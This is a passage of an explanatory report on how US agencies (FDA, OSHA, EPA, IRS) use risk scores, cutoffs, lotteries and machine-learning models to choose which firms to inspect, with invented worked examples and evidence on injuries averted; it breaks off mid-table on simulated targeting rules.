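# Algorithmic risk scoring for choosing which regulated firms are inspected

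## Why agencies score firms before inspecting them

Algorithmic risk scoring is one way for a government agency to decide which firms to inspect. A computer program calculates a risk score for each firm from the agency's records, such as the firm's size, industry, past violations and reported injuries. The agency ranks firms by score and sends inspectors to those near the top. Quotas, legal exemptions and staff decisions then change the list, sometimes substantially. The targeting rule is the whole procedure that turns scores, quotas and staff decisions into a list of firms to inspect.

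Much of the evidence on risk scoring comes from four US agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants that make food, drugs and medical devices. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspects sites that pollute. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines tax returns, which this report treats as inspections because each is also a costly check on one firm out of many. Each agency oversees far more firms than it has staff to check them.

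### Too many firms, too few inspectors

OSHA and its state partners have about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million worksites, or one inspector for every 70,000 workers, according to OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*. Federal inspectors made 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025, according to OSHA's enforcement summary. That is under 0.4% of the 8 million worksites, but state agencies inspect many of those sites. In fiscal year 2015, federal inspectors made 35,820 inspections and the states made 43,471, according to an older edition of *Commonly Used Statistics*. Together they equal just under 1% of worksites, and some were repeat visits. At that pace, the average workplace would be inspected about once a century. A 2026 report by the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions, puts the wait at 191 years with current staffing, as quoted by Georgetown University's Kalmanovitz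 Initiative.

Large partnerships are an even starker case. Partnerships pay no income tax themselves; their partners pay it on the profits. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, covers partnerships with at least $10 million in assets. They filed 140,577 returns for tax year 2011 and 334,686 for tax year 2023. Over the same period, the share that the IRS examined fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%, or from about 3,800 examinations to fewer than 335. The IRS generally has three years from filing to examine a return, so the 2023 rate may still rise, but the rate for tax year 2019 was already down to 0.1%.

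Federal EPA inspections also fell from nearly 22,000 in 2007 to 12,000 in 2017, according to *Innovations for environmental compliance*, a 2020 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

### Triggered and chosen inspections

An agency doesn't choose all of its inspections. Some respond to an event, such as a worker's death, an employee's complaint or a tip from another agency. Others are required by a statute that sets how often inspectors must visit. A targeting rule governs only the rest, which the agency is free to allocate.

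OSHA calls the two kinds "unprogrammed" and "programmed". Its *Field Operations Manual* ranks inspections in four tiers, from highest to lowest priority: imminent danger, deaths and catastrophes, complaints and referrals, and programmed inspections. The manual defines a programmed inspection as one that the agency schedules by "objective or neutral selection criteria". The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because staff also use judgment in deciding which complaints qualify for a visit, and a local office may set aside part of its capacity for a special program on, say, a dangerous dust, ahead of the usual order.

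In fiscal year 2025, OSHA chose 13,962 of its federal inspections, or 46%, while the other 16,311 were triggered by events such as complaints and deaths. Federal inspections fell by 4,352 between 2024 and 2025, and chosen inspections accounted for 3,208 of that drop. Triggered inspections take priority, and complaints and deaths keep arriving whatever the budget, so chosen inspections absorb most of the shortfall. An agency short of staff therefore has fewer inspections to use at its discretion, which gives it more reason to choose them carefully.

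### How agencies chose before scores

The oldest method is the fixed cycle, in which inspectors visit every firm of a given type at a set interval. Underground coal mines are the classic American case. Federal law requires inspectors to visit underground mines four times a year, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. A cycle is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but it devotes as much effort to the best mine as to the worst, and it works only if the agency has enough staff to maintain it. The Labor Department's inspector general criticized the mine agency for dropping mandatory visits at 176 mines that its inspectors could not initially enter, which left a gap of two to four years.

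Most agencies lack the resources to inspect every firm on a regular cycle and have relied on their inspectors' judgment to choose. An experienced inspector knows which plants have changed hands or cut their maintenance crew, information that may not be in any database. But inspectors' judgments differ, each inspector has seen only part of the territory, and outsiders have little way to tell a good hunch from a grudge. Ribas and Bermudez (2022), in *Risk-based regulation for all*, describe regulators using rules of thumb because nobody has told them how to use their data to choose which firms to inspect.

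Choosing firms by lottery removes hunches from the decision. OSHA does this for construction, where sites open and close too fast for a stable list of employers. Its national office sends each local office a randomly selected list of active projects. Random inspections are poor at finding violations because they fall on good and bad firms alike. Ribas and Bermudez report a consensus that choosing purely at random is a bad option, though they cite a single 2012 work for it. But random inspections do give an unbiased estimate of how common violations are among all firms. In the early 2000s the EPA evaluated random samples of the facilities it regulates and found that 61% of municipalities with combined storm and waste sewers lacked adequate minimum controls on overflows. If the agency had looked only at towns it already suspected, that percentage would have applied only to those towns.

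The method closest to a score is a simple threshold. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied an OSHA plan, Site-Specific Targeting, that marked a workplace for inspection if its rate of injury cases exceeded a cutoff. Under the amended version that OSHA announced in May 2025, a workplace outside construction with 20 or more employees can be listed for any of four reasons: a high injury rate in 2023, a rising rate that is at least twice the private-sector average, a rate well below its industry's average, or no 2023 report.

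The last two grounds make sense because employers report their own injuries. A very low rate can mean that a plant is safe or that it doesn't record its injuries. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) describes an inspector general's audit that found that, on average, 59% of establishments failed to submit their required yearly reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA could not tell whether a particular establishment had to file, so it could not follow up on missing reports.

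Thresholds have another weakness because a firm's injury rate fluctuates from year to year. The economics blog Conversable Economist gives the example of a firm that has one bad episode in 20 years and fixes the cause at once. If the agency uses that year's rate, it puts the firm on the high-priority list, and the inspector finds little left to correct. A researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, complained that selection by injury rate alone sent OSHA to many "sheep in wolves' clothing" and missed dangerous firms, including those that underreport injuries and those whose hazards have not hurt anybody yet.

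Scoring was meant to fix this. A score can draw on several years of records and on facts that a cutoff ignores. The Pennsylvania group, for example, proposed testing signs of financial trouble and evidence that a firm flouts other agencies' rules. A score also ranks firms, while a cutoff only divides them into two groups. And when a computer derives the weights from thousands of past inspections, an inspector in one state benefits from what colleagues found in another. Whether these gains appear in practice has to be tested, and a score built on the same faulty reports will have the same faults.

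### One firm through the pipeline

Harlow Castings, a metal foundry with 60 employees, and the agency that oversees it are both invented. The agency regulates 4,000 foundries and machine shops and can carry out 200 inspections of its own choosing a year.

Scoring begins with the agency's records. They show that Harlow reported four, six and five injuries in the last three years, that a worker complained in 2022, and that an inspector cited an unguarded machine in 2019. The agency has no injury figures for some of the other 3,999 firms.

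Next comes the score. The agency's analysts have assembled several years of past inspections and attached to each a label, meaning the recorded outcome from which the model learns. Here the label is "severe violation found", yes or no. The program looks for combinations of facts that tended to go with a yes, then applies them to every firm on file. For Harlow it produces 0.31, an estimated 31% chance that a visit would turn up a severe violation. Before anyone relied on such numbers, the analysts ran a back-test: they kept the most recent year's inspections out of the model's training, had the model score those firms from older records, and compared the scores with what inspectors had in fact found. A back-test is cheap, but it can use only firms that somebody chose to inspect, because the rest have no outcome to compare. (Some agencies skip the training and let experts assign points to each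 risk factor. The later steps are the same.)

The program ranks Harlow 120th of the 4,000 firms, inside the top 200. Staff then remove firms that have closed, were visited last spring or are legally protected from inspection. OSHA, for instance, exempts members of certain voluntary safety programs from programmed inspections, and Congress bars it from inspecting many small employers in low-hazard industries. Staff may also add firms. After the IRS used a model to help pick 78 of the largest partnerships, it added others that had dealings with them, bringing the total to 82 returns.

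A firm on the list may still not be inspected. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets didn't add up. Of these, 163 did not reply, and the agency rejected the answers of another 182. In April 2024 the IRS decided not to examine any of them based on those responses, because it was short of staff and the legal deadline was too close. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration attributed some of the delay to duplicate steps in the review.

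Harlow is inspected, and the inspector finds a furnace platform without a railing and records a severe violation, which counts as a hit. Suppose that 70 of the year's 200 inspections end this way. The hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation of the kind sought, is then 35%. That figure is hard to judge without a comparison. If the agency had also inspected some foundries chosen by lottery and found severe violations at 14% of them, it would know that its targeting rule found them at two and a half times the rate of random selection. Tax agencies usually report the no-change rate instead, which is the share of examinations that end with no adjustment to the return. For US partnerships, it rose from 44% for tax year 2014 to 47% for tax year 2021.

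Someone then has to enter the result in a database, and this step can go wrong. In 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general warned OSHA that it might have made nearly 500 inspections of small, low-risk employers that Congress had put off limits. OSHA reviewed 27 of the files. It found four inspections that fitted none of the legal exceptions and attributed the other 23 to coding errors. This was an initial review of a small batch, but it suggests that a model trained on such records would learn partly from data-entry errors.

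The agency adds Harlow's inspection result to its files as a new label and uses it to train next year's model. The agency didn't inspect the firm ranked 201st, so that firm has no label, though it may have had three missing railings.

### What a targeting rule can aim at

The agency in this example aimed to find violations. This is a natural goal, though not the only one, because inspectors record violations and looking for them minimizes wasted visits and needless trouble for honest firms.

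A rule can instead aim to prevent harm by sending inspectors where a visit will avert the most injuries, pollution or lost tax. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the lottery in an OSHA program to measure this effect, and found that an inspection led on average to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Such a rule may accept a low hit rate. Conversable Economist gives the example of ten audits of people with incomes above $10 million, in which nine find nothing and the tenth brings in $500,000. The hit rate is only 10%, but the average return is $50,000 an audit. TIGTA cites research, in which the IRS took part, that put the return on examining complex partnerships at $20 for every dollar spent, even though no-change results are common in these examinations.

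The third possible aim is deterrence, which means getting firms that no inspector will visit to comply because they might be inspected. In the standard economic account, a firm obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the expected penalty. In an invented example, a railing costs $20,000, the fine for not having one is $100,000, and the chance of a visit is 1% a year. The expected fine is $1,000 a year, so an owner who cared about nothing else would not install the railing. Real owners also worry about injured workers and lawsuits, and the SIEPR brief points out that many small firms don't know the rules well enough to make this calculation. A targeting rule affects the calculation by changing the chance of a visit. A lottery gives every foundry the same chance, whereas under the ranked list Harlow, at 120th, can count on a visit, and a shop at 3,000th can count on not getting one if its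 owner knows where it ranks.

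## How the FDA, OSHA, EPA and IRS build their scores

The four agencies differ in which facts go into the score, how they combine them, and who decides how much each one counts. At the FDA's drug center, experts set the weights. OSHA uses a cutoff followed by a lottery, with no weights. For the EPA, university researchers had a computer derive the weights from past inspections. Since 1969, the IRS has scored tax returns with a formula fitted to audit results. It recently added models that don't use audit results and instead measure how far a return differs from others like it.

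### Expert weights at the FDA

Federal law once required the FDA to inspect every American drug plant at least every two years. By 2004 the agency could not keep up. Over 25 years the number of registered drug establishments had grown by more than 400%, while inspections had fallen by more than 60%. District managers chose plants informally, drawing on what they knew of local inspection history and corporate culture. The plan for a more systematic method appeared in FDA's *Risk-Based Method for Prioritizing CGMP Inspections of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Sites* (2004). (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice, the federal quality rules for making drugs.)

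Staff from across the FDA first listed more than 70 factors they thought could predict a badly made drug. They dropped many because the agency lacked data or could not tie the data to a particular plant. They sorted the rest into three groups and used a different method to set the weights for each group.

For the product itself, the FDA used recall records from 1997 to 2003, and gave more weight to types of drug that companies had recalled often and for serious hazards. It had no database for the manufacturing process, so it surveyed its own experts, who ranked how likely each kind of production was to go out of control or let in contamination. Statisticians turned the answers into weights. Facts about the plant, such as its past violations and output, came from the agency's files.

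The plant's score was a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + …

The FDA's weights took fixed values such as 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 6, so one factor could count 60 times as much as another. Because the score is a plain sum, a poor record adds as many points at a plant that makes tablets as at one that makes sterile injections, where it may be far more dangerous. In 2004 the FDA was still studying whether to add terms for such combinations of factors. The FDA called the scale arbitrary, and a score of 80 means only that a plant ranks above one with 79.

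In 2012 Congress dropped the two-year rule and told the FDA to schedule inspections of domestic and foreign drug plants based on their risk. FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023), the drug center's current manual, covers routine inspections of plants that make drugs for people, except a few types, such as medical-gas sites, which have their own selection process. The center's catalog held 4,619 sites worldwide at the end of fiscal year 2024, 41% of them in the United States, according to The Medicine Maker's *Tightened Surveillance*.

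Wan, in *CDER Site Selection Model*, a set of slides by an FDA data-science supervisor, groups the inputs under six headings:

- Compliance history is what earlier FDA inspections found.
- Product risk depends on the drug: whether it must be sterile, how patients take it, how concentrated it is, and whether a small error in the dose can do harm.
- Facility type separates a manufacturer from a site that only packages or tests.
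- Time since the last inspection includes the case of a plant that the FDA has never visited.
- Hazard signals are recalls, defect alerts, and reports of side effects that may trace back to production.
- Patient exposure reflects how much of a drug reaches patients, which the FDA can estimate from the production volumes that companies must now report.

In 2023 the FDA's drug center began counting the compliance record of other plants in the same country or region toward a plant's risk score. Congress had made that record a factor the year before. Violations at those plants can therefore raise the score of a plant with a clean history.

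Unlike the other inputs, time since the last inspection grows every year that a plant goes uninspected. If this input has enough weight, even a low-risk plant eventually rises high enough on the list to be inspected, so the score partly preserves the old fixed inspection cycle.

This example shows how much the scores depend on the weights. The three plants, their ratings (from 0 to 3) and the weights are invented. Each cell gives the rating, with the resulting points in parentheses.

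| Factor | Invented weight | Injection plant, visited two years ago | Overseas tablet plant, visited six years ago | New skin-cream packager, never visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance history | 3 | 0 (0) | 2 (6) | 0 (0) |
| Product risk | 3 | 3 (9) | 1 (3) | 1 (3) |
| Time since last inspection | 2 | 1 (2) | 3 (6) | 3 (6) |
| Hazard signals | 2 | 1 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Facility type | 1 | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |
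| Patient exposure | 1 | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 1 (1) |
| Country or region record | 1 | 0 (0) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |
| **Score** | | **17** | **22** | **11** |

The tablet plant ranks first. But if the experts raise the weight on product risk from 3 to 6, the injection plant rises to 26 points, above the tablet plant's 25, even though neither plant has changed. How much a sterile product should count relative to a poor record is a judgment about public health, and whoever sets the weights makes that judgment for every plant on the list.

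The packager comes last under both sets of weights but still gets a visit, because the FDA assigns an inspection to every plant that has never had a routine one. The FDA also takes some of the worst plants off the routine list. These are plants whose last inspection was graded "official action indicated", where enforcement staff decide when to return, and plants on import alert, the FDA's list of goods to stop at the border. So the score mostly sets the order among plants that the FDA has already inspected and did not find in serious breach.

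A working group reviews the factors and weights every year, and a steering committee approves any change. Academics reviewed the model at its last major revision, and staff test whether the factors correlate with outcomes. The FDA has also used machine learning to analyze ten years of site inspections. Citeline's *US FDA’s Machine Learning Analysis Suggests Where To Look For Manufacturing Site* reports that the analysis found quality factors, some of them obscure, that the agency may use in future targeting.

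The FDA publishes the names of the factors, the review process and the rules for exceptions. It does not publish the weights, the rating scales, or any plant's score or rank. In 2004 it wrote that it withheld them so that it could enforce the law effectively. Morgan Lewis' *Reassessing Drug Inspection Targets*, a law firm's note to drug companies, points out that the manual doesn't even specify which dosage forms the agency considers riskier. For most factors, a plant manager can tell whether they raise or lower the score but not by how much, and as the example shows, that isn't enough to work out a rank.

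### A cutoff and a lottery at OSHA

OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting program relies on a single number, the rate of injuries and illnesses serious enough to keep workers away from the job, restrict their duties or force a transfer. OSHA calls it the DART rate and expresses it per 100 full-time workers:

DART rate = number of such cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked in the year

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a total of 50 weeks at 40 hours a week. Harlow Castings, the invented foundry, has 60 employees and reported five injuries last year. If all five were this serious and its employees worked 120,000 hours in total, its rate is 8.3. The average for private employers between 2001 and 2010 was 2.3.

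OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) is the directive in force in 2026. It took effect on May 20, 2025, and expires after two years unless OSHA replaces it. OSHA's *Directives Search* lists no newer directive for the program among its 2026 entries.

Average rates differ widely between industries, so OSHA sets one cutoff for manufacturing and another for all other industries except construction. The directive doesn't give either figure, but cutoffs are available for an earlier version of the program, which Johnson and colleagues studied. In 2008, a workplace went on the primary list if its rate was 11 or more and on the secondary list if it was between 7 and 11. Harlow, with a rate of 8.3, would have been on the secondary list. A parallel test counted only injuries that kept people off work. That year the primary list held roughly 3,500 workplaces and the secondary list roughly 7,000.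 Local offices moved on to their secondary lists only after attempting every inspection on their primary lists.

A workplace below the cutoff can still qualify on a rising rate, but only if the rate rose every year from 2021 to 2023. Harlow's count went from four to six to five, so it would not qualify this way. OSHA lists only a random sample of the workplaces that reported low rates or sent no report.

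Each local office then decides how many workplaces it can handle in one batch, normally between 5 and 50, and OSHA's software picks that many at random from the office's list. The office may visit them in any order, but with limited exceptions it must start an inspection at every one before drawing another batch. It removes workplaces that are closed, exempt, or had a comprehensive inspection in the past 36 months, and must record the reason each time.

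A plant with a rate of 30 has the same chance of being drawn as one that barely crossed the cutoff, so the draw ignores information that a ranked list would use. But the draw also prevents local staff from steering inspectors toward or away from a particular employer, and it lets researchers compare listed workplaces that the software picked with those it didn't pick, as Johnson and colleagues did. That comparison cannot show how common violations are among employers in general, because it covers only workplaces on the list.

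By the end of the fourth year after the list came out, inspectors had completed a targeted inspection at 78% of the picked workplaces that Johnson and colleagues studied. They had also completed one at 28% of the workplaces not picked, because those could be picked in a later draw.

OSHA describes Site-Specific Targeting as its main program for choosing individual workplaces outside construction, but it produced only 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, or about 390 a year. That is under 3% of the inspections that OSHA chose for itself in fiscal year 2025. The rest come from the construction lottery and from special programs on particular hazards or industries. OSHA reports that the 652 inspections found more violations per visit than its other chosen inspections outside construction, but about as many serious ones.

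OSHA's score has only one input, so nobody there sets weights. The national office's main decision is where to put the cutoffs. Employers supply the data, and the weaknesses of their reports carry over into the inspection list. Only OSHA and its state partners can see which workplaces are on it, and in the earlier program an employer found out when the inspector arrived.

### Trees and forests for the EPA

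In the FDA's model, people decide how much a past violation should count. In supervised learning, a computer instead estimates this from the labels of past inspections, as in the Harlow example.

*Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone 2018) describes a predictive model that the University of Chicago's Energy & Environment Lab built with the EPA's enforcement office. It covers sites that handle hazardous waste under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act. The lab assembled 15 years of records and tens of thousands of variables on each site's location, industry and enforcement history, including its record under other laws such as the Clean Air Act. One fact can supply many variables, since violations over the past one, three and five years can each be counted separately.

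The model predicts whether an inspection will find a severe violation. To back-test it, the lab trained it on records from 2000 to 2013 and had it score sites for 2014.

The building block is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts sites into groups. Greenstone's example uses three questions: whether the site was inspected in the last year, whether it had a violation in the last five years, and whether it shipped more than five tons of waste.

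Suppose a program arranges such questions using 1,000 past inspections, 200 of which found a severe violation (all counts are invented). It tries every available question and keeps the one that best separates the severe cases from the rest. A common measure of how mixed a group is is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of severe cases in the group. This is the chance that two inspections picked at random from the group had different results, so it is zero when all the results are the same. For the full set, p is 0.2 and the measure is 0.32.

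Suppose the program first tries the five-ton question. Of the 500 sites that shipped more, 22% had severe violations, against 18% of the 500 that shipped less. The average for the two groups is 0.319, almost no improvement. Then it tries past violations. Of the 300 sites with a violation in the last five years, 40% had a severe one this time, against 11% of the other 700. The average falls to 0.286, so the program asks this question first. It then repeats the search inside each group, and might end up with these four:

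| Answers | Past inspections | Severe violations found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation in last five years; shipped more than five tons | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Violation in last five years; shipped five tons or less | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| No violation in last five years; not inspected in last year | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| No violation in last five years; inspected in last year | 200 | 10 | 5% |

A new site with a violation three years ago and eight tons of waste falls into the top row, and its score is 0.60.

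The five-ton question was nearly useless at the start but very useful within the group with past violations. A decision tree finds this kind of combination automatically, but a weighted sum like the FDA's includes it only if someone adds a term for it.

A single tree is unreliable, however. If a few dozen of the 1,000 inspections had turned out differently, the program might have chosen another first question, which would have changed everything below it. A random forest deals with this by growing hundreds of trees, each from a different random draw of the past inspections. For each question in a tree, the program considers only a random handful of the variables. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and averaging their answers cancels many of those mistakes. If three trees put a site at 0.60, 0.35 and 0.40, its score is 0.45.

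The model estimates the chance that an inspection would find a severe violation, which is easier to interpret than the FDA's points. In the test on 2014 records and in an early field trial, the model's choices turned up more severe violations than the EPA's own. The EPA's compliance office planned to put the model into an online tool that states could use to plan inspections.

Nobody at the EPA sets the weights in its random forest, and there is no list of weights to publish, because the same fact can raise a score in one tree and lower it in another. People still make the most important decisions by choosing the label, the years of data and the variables. The labels come only from sites that somebody had decided to inspect.

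### The IRS: audit results or odd returns

The IRS introduced the discriminant function, or DIF, in 1969 to score income tax returns for audit. IRS managers don't count DIF as AI, but TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) classes it as supervised learning, because its formula comes from returns that auditors have already checked.

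Discriminant analysis compares audited returns that needed a significant correction with those that didn't, and finds the weighted sum of figures on the return that best separates the two groups. Suppose that, for one type of small business, the returns that auditors corrected had claimed car expenses averaging 20% of income, while the correct returns had claimed 8%, with little overlap. That ratio would get a large weight, while an item that looked the same in both groups would get a weight near zero. The IRS applies the formula to each new return and passes the returns to its staff in descending order of score.

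The IRS calculates its DIF score much as the FDA calculates its score, but the weights come from audits of a statistically representative sample of taxpayers. The IRS keeps the formula secret. It used DIF to select about 29% of the field audits that its small-business division closed in fiscal year 2023, though the share varies widely from year to year.

Keeping a formula of this type current requires new audits, which are slow and expensive. The IRS's equivalent for corporations, the Discriminant Analysis System, performed poorly. Nearly half of the audits it prompted between fiscal years 2015 and 2018 ended with no change to the return.

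In March 2021, the IRS began using the Line Anomaly Recommender for corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million. The program uses unsupervised learning, which finds regular patterns in unlabeled data, so it needs no audit results. IRS staff use it for a narrow purpose, to choose returns on which new examiners can train.

The model predicts each line of a return from the other lines. For example, a wholesaler might report $50 million in sales, $35 million in cost of goods, $6 million in payroll and $5 million in "other deductions". The model, trained on thousands of other corporate returns, estimates that a company with these sales, costs and payroll would have other deductions of about $1.5 million. The reported figure is $3.5 million higher, so that line gets a high risk score. The model scores every line this way and also produces a score for the whole return. The IRS retrains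 it on all of the latest year's returns in the same class, so it keeps up with changes in business and tax law without the IRS having to wait for audits to close.

But an unusual return may be legal. The wholesaler may have paid to settle a lawsuit that year and deducted the cost correctly. The opposite error is harder to notice. If most companies in a class take the same improper deduction, the program will come to predict it, and a company that leaves it out will look unusual. The model measures what is common among taxpayers and has no information about what the law allows.

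Analysts can narrow the gap by counting only differences that favor the taxpayer. The IRS tried this in a model for choosing which individual returns to audit. The model assumes that people who cheat understate income or overstate expenses. In a pilot, the audits it chose brought in more tax per hour, but a larger share of them ended with no change. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model when TIGTA published its report.

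For individual returns, the IRS still uses DIF to pick the return, but a newer model now applies the same line-by-line method to mark the three items that most deserve an examiner's attention. Employees used to mark items by hand, and IRS managers said that employees given the same batch of returns reached different conclusions. The change freed 14 employees to conduct audits. Examiners may ignore the three suggestions or add their own.

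When the Line Anomaly Recommender flags returns, IRS specialists read them and judge which are high risk. The specialists don't see the scores, so a high score can't sway them, but they also can't see which line made a return stand out. Returns they rate as high risk go to field offices that have room to audit them.

The Large Partnership Compliance model covers a few very large taxpayers. For tax year 2021, the IRS identified 1,617 potential large partnerships. It ran their returns, including all attached forms and schedules, through a program that searched for outliers, such as expenses far above those of other filers. The IRS passed 150 returns to its reviewers, and 79 of the 82 returns it then audited came from that group. These partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion.

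The specialists' part of the partnership model is harder to describe, because one of the model's two components is blacked out in the published report. Elsewhere, TIGTA refers to the "input of subject matter experts" alongside the data science, and IRS managers said the model covers risks in partnership tax, general accounting and international tax. Specialists can add knowledge that a search for outliers lacks, such as that heavy expenses are normal for a partnership in its first year of building a pipeline, or that the courts have rejected a scheme that looks ordinary on paper.

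The IRS builds a new version of its model each year from the previous year's returns. It tested the model before using it but ran no pilot, and none of the 82 audits had closed when TIGTA reviewed them. The IRS has also begun checking a sample of returns that the model rated as free of risk, which can show what the model misses.

TIGTA's main criticism is that the IRS cannot show whether the new models choose audits better than the old methods. The IRS has no separate figures on the results of audits chosen by the Line Anomaly Recommender. TIGTA recommended feeding audit results back into the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing. Outsiders have even less information, since GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, lists 57 uses of AI at the IRS as of June 2025 but includes only those the agency could make public.

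| Design | Inputs | Computation | Output | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Site Selection Model | Inspection record, drug type, recalls, volume, time since last visit, country record | Weighted sum, with exceptions such as plants never inspected | Ranked list of plants | FDA experts, with yearly committee approval |
| OSHA Site-Specific Targeting | Injury rates that employers report | Cutoff, then a lottery | Random batch of workplaces for each local office | No weights; the national office sets the cutoffs |
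| EPA hazardous-waste model | 15 years of records, tens of thousands of variables | Random forest trained on past inspections | Estimated chance of finding a severe violation | The program, from labels that people chose |
| IRS discriminant function (DIF) | Figures on the tax return | Weighted sum fitted to audit results | Returns in descending order of score | A statistical fit to representative audits |
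| IRS Line Anomaly Recommender and Large Partnership Compliance model | All returns from similar filers | Gaps between reported and predicted figures, or a search for outliers | Unusual returns for specialists to review | The program, from filing patterns without audit results; specialists make the final choice |

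## Choosing what the score predicts

The EPA's hazardous-waste model estimates the chance that an inspector will find a severe violation. OSHA's cutoff uses a workplace's injury rate as a rough guide to how many workers will get hurt there. An agency could also rank firms by how much harm a visit would prevent. These three targets can rank the same firms quite differently, so an agency has to choose its target before building a model.

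The chance of a violation is a probability, such as the 0.31 for Harlow Castings. Expected harm is an amount, for example the number of injuries a plant is likely to have over the next five years if no inspector comes. Averted harm is the difference that an inspection makes:

averted harm = expected harm without an inspection − expected harm with an inspection

Here are three invented plants, with injuries counted over five years:

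| Plant | Chance of finding a severe violation | Expected injuries without an inspection | Expected injuries with an inspection | Averted injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| B | 30% | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 60% | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

An agency that can inspect only one plant would choose plant C if it wanted to find violations, plant A if it ranked plants by expected harm, and plant B if it ranked them by the harm an inspection would prevent. Inspecting A instead of B would lead to two more injuries, even though A is the more dangerous plant.

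Plant A might be a warehouse where most injuries are back strains from lifting, which a single inspection does little to prevent. Plant C might store chemicals improperly in a room that few workers enter. Plant B's managers may be willing to act on advice. OSHA inspectors talk to managers about violations and about the strengths and weaknesses of their safety program, so a visit can prevent injuries even where there are few violations to cite.

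The targets also need different data. Violation labels exist only for inspected firms. Predicting expected harm requires records of harm, which OSHA can get from employers' injury reports even for plants it hasn't inspected. Averted harm has no label, because nobody can observe the same plant both with and without an inspection in a given year. An agency can estimate the average harm averted by choosing plants for inspection by lottery and comparing them with the plants not chosen. Without a lottery, the comparison is biased because agencies send inspectors to worse plants.

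### What OSHA's lottery showed

Johnson and colleagues used the lottery in OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting program for this purpose. They took the program's lists for 2001 to 2010 in states where federal OSHA does the inspecting, and kept only the local offices that had picked some of their listed workplaces at random. That left 16,141 listings, one for each year a workplace was on a list. OSHA's software had picked 6,977 for inspection and left out 9,164. More than half of the listings were in manufacturing, and most of the rest were in warehousing, transportation, wholesale trade and nursing homes. The researchers then counted serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) in the year of the list and the four years after it.

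Workplaces that the software picked had 3.5% fewer serious injuries than those it passed over. The effect of an actual inspection must be larger, because inspectors did not visit some of the picked workplaces and eventually visited some of the others. Adjusting for this gives the published estimate of a 9% reduction, or 2.4 fewer injuries over five years, which implies that a typical workplace on the list would otherwise have had about 27.

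The researchers valued a serious injury at about $54,000 in 2018 dollars, counting medical costs, lost wages and lost household work. On that basis, each inspection was worth roughly $125,000, or 35 times what it cost OSHA.

The 9% figure is less certain than the 3.5%. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that helped fund the study, reviewed the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance. That analysis covered four years instead of five and did not adjust for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later. It estimated the effect of an inspection at 4%, or 0.8 injuries, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Arnold Ventures called it "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The published estimate of 3.5% is narrowly significant.

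Other evidence also suggests that inspections reduce injuries, but it doesn't settle by how much. Johnson and colleagues also compared workplaces just above OSHA's cutoff with those just below it, which implied that an inspection cut serious injuries by about 22% in the following year. This estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, and the effect may fade with time. The three researchers' earlier study of random inspections in California found a 9.4% fall in injury rates, according to their own article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*.

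A separate trial for the Labor Department found no statistically significant effect. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, randomly assigned 2,520 worksites to a warning letter, a letter plus an inspection, or neither. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Even together with a companion analysis, it could rule out only that inspections cut injury rates by more than 40%, so it could easily have missed a true effect of 9%.

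### Estimating the effect at each workplace

Johnson and colleagues used a method called a causal forest to estimate how many injuries an inspection would avert at each workplace, because an agency can't use an average effect to rank workplaces.

A causal forest resembles the random forest in the EPA's model, but the program chooses questions that separate workplaces by how many injuries inspections prevent, rather than by how many injuries occur. Suppose it tests the question "more than 200 employees?" on an invented set of lottery results. Among the large workplaces, those picked in the lottery averaged 8.8 injuries a year and the others 10.0, a difference of 1.2. Among the small ones, the averages were 2.9 and 3.0, a difference of 0.1. The question is useful because the two differences are far apart. The program repeats this within each group, and the rest works as in a random forest.

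The researchers gave the program about 30 variables, including industry, hours worked, injuries in earlier years, past complaints, and a credit score. To predict injuries, they used a different tool, Super Learner, which combines the predictions of several models. They trained it only on workplaces the lottery had not selected, because inspections would have lowered the injury counts at the others.

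A causal forest with so many facts to choose from can mistake luck for a pattern, so the researchers trained both models on a random half of the lottery workplaces and tested them on the other half. Among the test workplaces that a given rule would have selected, they compared those the lottery had picked with those it hadn't. This comparison measures how many injuries inspections prevented in that group, even if the forest's estimate for each plant was poor. They repeated this with 250 random splits and used the median result.

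### The simulated rules

The researchers then asked how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had made the same number of inspections but chosen workplaces by another rule. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| Rule for choosing workplaces | What the agency needs | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's actual program |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's cutoff and lottery | One year of injury rates | 1.0 |
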